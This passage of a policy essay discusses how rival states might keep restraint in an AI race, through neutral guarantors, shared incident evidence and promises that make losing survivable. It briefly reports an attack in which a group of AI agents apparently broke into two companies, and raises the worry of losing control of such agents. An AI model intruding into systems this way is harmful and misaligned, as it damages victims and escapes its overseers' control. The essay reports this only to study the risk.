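Between states, a guarantor would have to be willing to punish a great power. Neutral countries could hold deposits, as described earlier, or refuse loans and chips to whoever broke the cap. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel could exclude a state or company from valuable markets. But the states with the most power over chips and markets are likely to be in the war or allied with one side. The American government could enforce a limit among American companies, but China would have no reason to accept it as a neutral judge. Using a guarantor in a war between great powers was still only an idea in 2026.

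### Evidence that both sides believe

A large enough shared danger can preserve restraint even when AGI is near, as in the RAND model of the AI race. If leaders have underestimated the danger, better evidence of it could also preserve restraint.

The Hugging Face attack suggests how this might work. It did little economic damage, but OpenAI paused training, and Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down. He argued that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it. Rival governments could share reports of such incidents through the hotline, including the tests others would need to reproduce the results.

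The same report can also make AI look more useful. A general who reads that a group of agents broke into two companies may worry about losing control of them, or may want similar agents to use against the enemy. An enemy might also suspect that the report was invented to slow it down, so evidence that each side can reproduce is much more valuable than a warning. And a losing leader may fully understand the danger and accept it anyway, as the losing faction did in the earlier example.

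In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the greatest danger, and that a faster and more open race could make states less likely to misjudge one another. Brundage, by contrast, thinks the speed of the race causes developers to neglect safety. Openness matters more than speed for a cap on concessions, because a fast race in which both sides hide their accidents would give neither much reason to be careful.

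Developers had made progress on sharing evidence by late 2026. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, OpenAI has described its pause in some detail, and the two governments have taken steps towards a channel for incidents. None of this has been tested in a war, when each side would have strong reasons to hide an accident involving its own weapons.

### Making defeat survivable

The measures above do little to restrain a leader who expects defeat to ruin them. The remedy is to make losing less terrible. In the earlier calculation, this could keep a losing faction to the cap and harm the winner less than the AI gamble would. In war, the winning side could offer amnesty, safe exile or a guarantee that the loser's state would survive. In an AI race, it could promise the loser a share of the benefits. Karl Mueller, in the 2025 collection, includes technology-sharing agreements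 among the rewards that could make peace more attractive than attacking a rival's AI industry.

The loser has to believe the promise, which is difficult if the winner will soon be much stronger. The winner would be more convincing if it handed over something at once, such as chips, or gave a neutral country control over part of the benefits. But a state has good reason not to give chips to an enemy that might use them to continue the war.

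Current policy mostly does the opposite. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls may preserve an American lead that leaves time for safety work. But if Chinese leaders conclude that second place would leave them permanently weak, they have more reason to take risks to avoid it. A compromise might keep the chip controls while promising China access to medicines and other civilian benefits of AI, with the first deliveries made before anyone has won.

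Governments know how to negotiate amnesties and surrender terms, but guarantees for a state that falls behind in AI are much less developed. These guarantees would be easiest to arrange before either side knew which one would need them.
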